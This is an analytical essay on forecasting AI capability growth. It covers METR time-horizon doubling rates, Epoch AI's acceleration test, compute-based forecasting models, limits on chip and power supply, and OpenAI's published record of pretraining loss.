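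METR published the method in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3x a year. GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could do tasks of a little over five hours, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

### The faster rate since 2024

METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and calculated the doubling time again, both for the whole period and for recent models only:

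| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A model with a five-hour horizon needs 5.1 more doublings to reach 167 hours, or one working month. That takes about 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 18 months if it doubles every 3.5. Over ten years, the horizon would grow about 145,000-fold at the slower rate and about 21-billion-fold at the faster one. Published estimates of price-performance, by comparison, differ about fourfold over a decade. Even at the slower rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to more than 350 years of one person's work, and it isn't clear what a horizon that long would mean.

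Some of the steepening comes from METR's revision of its tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured with both sets of tasks. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who combined old estimates for early models with new estimates for recent ones would therefore see some acceleration even if the models had improved at a steady rate. But the original tasks also show a much faster rate since 2024, so the revision can't explain all of the steepening.

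The speedup may also have been more gradual than the word "break" suggests. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) used the original tasks to put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

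The break looks different when the models are separated by company. Every model that set a record up to May 2024 came from OpenAI, and after that Anthropic and xAI set some too. By METR's revised estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, hardly more than the 3.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version released six months earlier. OpenAI's o3 then reached 121 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 74 days. From o3 to GPT-5, four months later, the doubling time lengthened to 137 days. Anthropic's horizon went from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 that November, a doubling every 113 days. So OpenAI's horizon seems to have made one big jump and then grown somewhat faster than before the jump, and the overall trend stayed steep partly because a second company was improving quickly. Each comparison uses only two models, and the interval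 for o3 alone runs from 74 to 201 minutes, so they show the general shape of the break without fixing its exact rate.

OpenAI's jump came with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. At first, reinforcement learning used a small part of a developer's compute, so developers could increase that part much faster than they could add chips. Once reinforcement learning uses a large part, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. If this explains most of the speedup, the old rate should return within a few years.

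A temporary speedup changes a ten-year forecast much less than a permanent one. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it ends up about 11 times longer than under the old trend, and every later milestone arrives two years earlier. A permanent change to the faster rate halves the time to every milestone.

### Epoch AI's test of the acceleration

A few recent points above a trend line don't prove that the trend has changed. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by asking which kind of curve best predicts results it hasn't been fitted to. The researchers used four measures of AI ability:

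- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff and measured how far it missed the later results, then added another observation and repeated the test. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the cutoff.

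Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at tests of that kind. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

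This is better evidence than the slope of a chart, because the curves were tested on results that weren't used to fit them. The acceleration may still be narrower than it looks, because all three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

The test can't validate a ten-year forecast. Six months is a twentieth of that time, and a straight line and a hyperbola can stay close together for six months and then diverge widely. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the best-performing curve, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate even for the recent past. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives the same warning about its own test of the trend, which fitted a line to earlier models and compared it with later ones.

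Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs gives an idea of how much the short record increases forecast error. With 20 yearly changes of data, the variance of a ten-year forecast is 15 times the yearly variance (10 + 100/20). With three, roughly the number since the break, it is about 43 times (10 + 100/3), and more than three quarters of that comes from error in estimating the average rate. The formula also assumes a constant rate, which is in doubt here.

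### A curve that levels off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a slowdown as well as they fit exponential growth. An S-curve looks like an exponential early on, but its absolute growth peaks at the inflection point and then slows. METR had tried fitting an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to METR's 15 record-setting models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

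Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because the two methods minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the few models with long horizons. METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting half the measured value counts the same for a four-minute horizon as for a four-hour one.

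Later data contradict this simple version. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Models released around June 2025 had horizons of roughly two hours, so the curve should flatten at about four. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, all of it above the predicted plateau.

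Ge and colleagues also offer a more interesting model, in which overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

time horizon ∝ base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

When one factor levels off, rapid growth in the other can keep their product rising almost exponentially. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, the long exponential trend came from a series of separate inventions and will end unless another arrives. They present this as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

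The hardware-limits side makes much the same argument about chips, except that it concerns new materials rather than new training methods. The steady-trend side can answer both arguments the same way, since Moore's law lasted for decades even though it depended on many separate inventions. But AI ability has a much shorter record, which makes it harder to judge how regularly new inventions arrive.

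The two-part model stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then falls below it, but METR's tasks reach their limit at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell from newer models which forecast is right. METR leaves models with horizons above 16 hours out of its trend lines, and at the rate measured since 2023, the best models would pass 16 hours around June 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. That is evidence against a general plateau, though abilities that are harder to test could still plateau.

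### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR needs long tasks to measure a long horizon, and it has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. Most of the tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

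When a model solves nearly every task in the test, its score depends on a few hard ones, so the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that such estimates are "extremely noisy". In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later she thought this was much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

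The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in the human times, failed human attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts the date of a milestone by about eight months at the old rate. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short.

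A larger uncertainty is how well success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. It estimates from other benchmarks that the best models would have an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale in September. The companies' internal figures are both around ten minutes, so the estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours come from a conversion between benchmarks and some of the work staff give to AI may be impossible. Still, a factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or four years of progress at the seven-month rate.

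*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, therefore covers tasks that require judgement as well as ones a computer can mark. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The quality of a research idea has no natural scale, and researchers have to mark each idea by hand.

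To connect any of this to chips, a forecaster needs to know both a model's time horizon and how much compute went into training it. Costa's audit shows how rarely the public record includes both. It covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026:

| | Closed models | Open-weight models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| Estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 | 26 |
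| Both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Only seven models in the sample have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to disclose enough to estimate the compute, but none of the 35 in the sample has a METR horizon. METR measured nearly all the closed models, but their developers increasingly keep the compute secret, and none of those from 2026 has a compute estimate. The seven models with both figures come from a few companies over a short period, so they can't be used to tell whether compute, algorithms or something else made the horizon grow. Costa adds that about 73 percent of the measurements in his record come from METR's programme. If its tasks are unrepresentative, few other measurements could reveal the error. One independent check is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks and also began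 to improve faster in 2026.

### From compute to task length

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker instead used theory to link the trend to hardware. In November 2025, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* worked out how slower compute growth would affect time horizons. It started from the observation that, up to 2025, both the time horizon and the compute that developers used for research and training had grown at constant rates. For OpenAI, which had the most complete data, the two trends had nearly the same slope.

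They assumed that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F is some function they left open. For the improvement of algorithms, they borrowed an equation from the economics of innovation:

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. As algorithms get better, A^β rises, and each further percent of improvement takes more experiments. With a fixed amount of compute for experiments, progress would get slower and slower. With steadily growing compute, it settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

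growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

The researchers calculate that this happens within months at the recent pace. So if training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's compute, effective compute grows in proportion to the total. And if the horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, every doubling of effective compute must have multiplied the horizon by the same factor. Putting the steps together gives

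growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

These growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale, so if compute growth slows from 4x a year to 2x, the rate halves. A horizon that doubled every seven months then doubles every 14 months.

Whitfill and his co-authors checked one part of this with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in compute but share their algorithms, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope accounted for 91 percent of the variation within the families, and for 95 percent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The researchers don't regard the check as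 decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

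The delay is longer at 80 percent because the 80 percent horizon is shorter today, so more of the growth it still needs comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose the growth rate halves three years from now. A milestone that was four years away would then need two more years instead of one, so it arrives a year late. A milestone that was seven years away would need eight more years instead of four, so it arrives four years late. Distant forecasts are therefore the most sensitive to a slowdown, even when its start date is known.

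In this projection, the delay comes entirely from spending, since chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the old rate. The same equation can be used to estimate the effect of a hardware stall. The table gives the months needed to go from five-hour tasks to one-month tasks, using the growth factors from Genewein and colleagues of 2.5x a year from investment and 1.5x from hardware. In the middle column, algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes 46 percent of past growth in the horizon to algorithms. The last column uses that figure and assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute.

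| What changes | Months, if algorithms depend on compute | Months, if algorithms don't |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 35 |
| Hardware stops improving | 51 | 42 |
| Investment stops growing | 116 | 57 |
| Both stop | Never | 77 |

The earlier calculations for effective compute treated hardware, investment and algorithms as independent. If algorithmic progress instead depends on compute, a hardware stall causes a delay of 16 months rather than 7 on these figures, as long as spending keeps rising. Once spending levels off, better chips are the only source of growth in compute, so a hardware stall would eventually stop progress altogether if algorithms depend on compute. This is a much stronger argument for the hardware-limits view than delays in transistor materials, provided that the assumption about algorithms is right.

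### The assumptions against the evidence of 2026

The evidence is against the first assumption, that the time horizon grows at a constant rate. METR's revised estimates and Epoch AI's test both indicate that growth sped up, while Epoch AI's dashboard still gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, about 5x a year. If growth in the horizon sped up and growth in compute didn't, then the factor linking them, which was assumed to be constant, has changed. A new way of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, can raise that factor.

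The forecast date is much earlier if task length keeps doubling every 131 days, the recent rate. The best models would then go from five-hour tasks in November 2025 to one-month tasks in about September 2027. OpenAI's projected slowdown starts after that, so it wouldn't delay the 50 percent milestone. If the speedup was temporary, the original forecast could still be more accurate.

The second assumption is that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. Whitfill and his co-authors acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation. The result stays the same if the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute, which is plausible because a company that cuts one will probably cut the other.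 They didn't test what happens if AI systems suddenly add a large amount of research labour.

That may now be happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The comparison period is the fast period after the break, so this would be a second acceleration.

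Davidson, who built the successor to Cotra's biological-anchors model, thinks this rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more compute (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He still thinks it quite possible that a compute shortage will slow progress later. Researchers may also be able to find some algorithms only by training larger models, which extra labour can't replace.

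The finding also surprised people who already expected rapid progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026. So a detailed model of AI progress was badly wrong over three months, for reasons unrelated to transistors.

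It is unclear how much weight to give METR's finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding covers one company and about a year of progress, measured mainly with the ECI instead of time horizons. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that AI research plausibly explains the speedup and that growth in compute doesn't. Outsiders can't check this without the redacted figures.

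Even if AI systems do most of the research, hardware still matters because those systems run on chips. To run twice as many, a company needs either twice the computing power or a way to run each one with half as much. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power each system needs for a while. So events in 2026 have weakened the strict claim that horizons grow in proportion to compute, but the last column of the table is probably wrong in the opposite direction, because it rests on the assumption that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute at all.

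### What could slow the growth of compute

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. It considered limits on electricity, chips and training data, as well as the delays when very many chips exchange results, and found that electricity and chips were the tightest limits. A run of that size would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At 5x a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest runs would reach that size around the end of 2028. Growth of 3.3x a year would be enough to reach it by the end of 2030. The closed 2026 models in Costa's record have no public compute estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether the largest runs are still growing at 5x a year.

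The electricity needed depends heavily on the chips. Suppose the run lasts 100 days on Nvidia's Rubin GPUs working at 40 percent of their peak speed. In 16-bit arithmetic it would take about 14 million GPUs, which would draw 26 gigawatts, roughly the output of 26 large nuclear reactors. In 8-bit arithmetic it would take about 3.3 million GPUs and 6 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce both figures by 2030. Developers can also divide a run among several sites, so that no single site needs all the power, if the connections between them are fast enough. The longest delays often come from getting permission to connect to the grid or waiting for turbines and transformers, which chip roadmaps don't cover.

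Memory and packaging limit how many AI chips manufacturers can finish. An AI chip keeps the model's numbers in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of DRAM beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Another factory then has to mount the processor and memory on a shared base with very fine wiring, and TSMC does most of this packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging can delay the use of finished processors and hold back compute for a year or two at a time. But manufacturers respond to high prices by building more capacity, so these shortages are a weaker reason to expect a ten-year slowdown.

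The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which slows Chinese developers and may leave more chips for everyone else. These rules therefore affect a forecast of Chinese AI more than a forecast of the world's best AI. A war or blockade around Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading chips, would affect nearly every developer, and trends in past data contain no information about either.

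Money is the limit most directly tied to the rate of hardware progress. At the 2023 price of about $30,000 per H100, the 2030 run would need about 58 million chips costing about $1.8 trillion. If price-performance improves 1.4x a year until 2030, chips with the same total capacity will cost about $170 billion. At 1.3x they will cost $280 billion, and at 1.5x about $100 billion. The developer could use the chips for other work after the 100 days, but it would have to raise the money first and also pay for buildings and power. The cost therefore varies by a factor of 2.7 across the range of published hardware rates. If investment keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will cover that difference in about 13 months. A developer whose budget has stopped growing would have to wait about three years for chips to become that much cheaper at 1.4x a year.

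## OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is the most regular measure of what extra training compute achieves. When the training method stays the same, developers can calculate a model's loss in advance from the compute they plan to use, and this is the best evidence that AI scaling is predictable. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models since 2022. They had barely changed for almost three years and then dropped quickly, which a scaling law alone could not have predicted.

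### How a scaling law works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, by giving every possible token a probability. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how testers turn these probabilities into a loss. For the sentence "I really like chocolate", they show the model "I really like" and note the probability it gives to "chocolate". They repeat this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results to get the loss, or log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that typically gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

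A scaling law relates loss to training compute:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−exponent)

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A programmer might give a variable any of several sensible names, and the preceding code doesn't determine which. More compute shrinks only the rest of the loss, called the reducible part. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts about 11 percent of what remains. Halving the reducible part takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

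OpenAI's researchers measured an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020, using a formula without a floor on the loss. Formulas that include a floor usually have a larger exponent, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the reducible loss.

### The GPT-4 prediction

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat, so OpenAI wanted to know the result before the run finished. It trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted a scaling law to these models' losses and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run had started. The prediction was very accurate, according to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

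The researchers measured loss on OpenAI's own code, which isn't on the internet and so was unlikely to be in the training data. OpenAI's staff still considered it their best test two years later. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes one of them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

The GPT-4 forecast spanned a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the price-performance of chips improves 1.5x a year, it takes about 23 years to improve that much. But the forecast looked only months ahead, to the end of a training run, and OpenAI controlled everything the prediction depended on, including the amount of compute, the data and the design of the model.

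GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that developers can predict loss from compute when the recipe (the model design, type of data and training method) stays fixed. Predicting loss for a calendar year is much harder, because a scaling law doesn't predict how much compute developers will put into pretraining that year or how much better their recipes will be.

### Thirteen models in four years

If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall by a little less each year. The table shows an example that starts at 0.99, the loss of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's test. In this example, effective compute grows 10x a year and the exponent is 0.05. The floor of 0.4 is an assumption, since nobody knows the real one.

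| Years after GPT-3.5 | Loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.045 |

The loss of OpenAI's models, by contrast, began to fall faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

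GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. By Raschka's definition, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent, while the later model gave it 47 percent. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one.

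The factor of seven is uncertain because only a few of the models came out after the break. METR now puts the speedup at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The early slope also averages two very different periods, since OpenAI's loss fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and was then close to flat for most of the time before 2026. A fall of 0.022 a year adds up to between 0.07 and 0.09 over three to four years, which is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

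### A pause and then a catch-up

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI stopped making its pretraining runs much larger and then started again. By OpenAI's own convention, described in the notes on GPT-4.5, each whole number in the GPT series stood for about 100 times more compute. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to follow this pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but OpenAI broke it. Many people had found the large GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI was dismayed that it was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

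*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw, adds that research had accumulated during the pause. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, then use its idle computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. By outside estimates, a very large run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for one. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

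OpenAI's figures fit this account. GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the later GPT-5.5, so in early 2025 the company could already reach a lower loss by training a larger model. The example in the table also fits, reaching 0.77 after four years, close to the 0.76 that OpenAI reached in 2026, though its decline is much smoother. This match doesn't test the scaling law, because a floor of 0 would have given 0.62 and a floor of 0.6 would have given 0.85. But it shows how a long flat period and a sudden drop can average out to an ordinary rate of progress. If that is what happened, the break matters much more for a forecast of 2027 than for one of 2036.

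OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the compute behind each model. Nobody can work it out from the losses, because the answer depends on the floor, which Pachocki himself lists as unknown according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. These are the increases in effective compute that a scaling law would require to get from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76:

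| Floor | With an exponent of 0.05 | With an exponent of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37x | 3x |
| 0.4 | 1,100x | 10x |
| 0.5 | 9,000x | 21x |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training compute instead of date. If the models fell on one smooth curve, compute would explain their losses, and only the timing of the runs would need explaining. If the recent models fell below the curve that fits the older ones, the training recipe must have improved as well.

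### Better data

Part of any improvement in the recipe probably came from data. In September, Patel and Han ran an experiment to separate the effects of data and model design (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). They took an openly published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations, such as an old design with new data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training data differed, so they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

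At the largest size, six years of better data and better designs improved the models as much as using 12 times and 3.7 times the compute, respectively. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new design helped about as much with old data as with new. Multiplied together, they are equivalent to a 44-fold increase in compute, or about 1.9x a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

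The experiment is a weak guide to OpenAI's models, because GPT-4 was trained with about two million times as much compute as the experiment's largest models. Patel and Han warn that small models gain unusually much from clean data, since they have little capacity to waste, while large models may do better with more text of lower quality. Patel and Han also think the main value of new designs was to make very large runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, which an experiment with small models can't measure. The experiment also doesn't explain the timing, because data improved over the whole six years and nothing in the results points to a jump in early 2026.

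If data drives progress in pretraining, a forecaster also has to consider whether developers will keep finding better text. The internet isn't growing fast enough to keep supplying it, and developers can filter the same text only so many times. Developers already use text written by AI models. Patel and Han didn't test how much this helps, but they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

### Measurement artefacts

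The shape of OpenAI's chart could also come partly from how the company measured loss. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, has raised this possibility. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

OpenAI's losses per token may not be comparable across models, because it changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it released GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose the new tokenizer covers the same text with 10 percent fewer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict on average, so an equally good model would have a loss of 1.00 per token instead of 0.90. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its chart understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the line before 2026 is too flat. The change can't explain why loss fell so fast almost two years later.

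Ord also points out that developers are training their models on more and more code, so loss on code might fall faster than loss on other text. Ivanov tested this indirectly in November in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other texts, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. OpenAI's models could still be different, but a focus on code is probably not the main reason for the drop.

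### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic's loss curve helps to choose between the explanations. Kaplan (2026) published it in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

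This favours the catch-up explanation. If a new discovery or AI researchers had sped up pretraining everywhere, a company that never paused should show a break about as sharp as OpenAI's. Anthropic's milder speedup could share a cause with part of OpenAI's, but most of the sevenfold change at OpenAI looks specific to that company.

### Loss and capability

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not predict what AI can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the difference equals about 16 months of progress at the rate Epoch AI has measured, 16.6 points a year. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. A record of pretraining losses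 would therefore hardly have shown the 2024 trend break that reasoning models caused.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a record of losses leaves out. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress did not show up in the loss (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent).

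The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. In a note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem in steps. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss hardly moves, and OpenAI's models have differed in how much they relied on that skill and how much on lower loss. A forecaster would have had to watch both loss and capability scores to catch the 2026 change and the earlier one in 2024, which did not show up in loss.

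OpenAI had already found this kind of limit with GPT-4. Its researchers also used small models to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but the technical report says that some abilities remained hard to predict.

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits to how low their losses may go. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and that a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game a limit. In their extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. They still favour a limit as one measure among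 several. If developers adopted a limit, the trend in loss would become partly a target, as the dates in the chip roadmaps were, and past losses would predict future ones less well.

### How much chips had to do with it

Chips have improved much more steadily than OpenAI's losses, and a steady trend can't cause a break in those losses. The largest recent jump in chips came after mid-2024, when price-performance roughly doubled, but under a scaling law, doubling compute lowers loss only slightly. Starting from GPT-4's loss of 0.91, with a floor of 0.4, it lowers loss by about 0.02 if the exponent is 0.05 and by about 0.05 if the exponent is 0.15. Loss actually fell by 0.15, from 0.91 to 0.76, so the jump in price-performance could account for between a tenth and a third of the fall.

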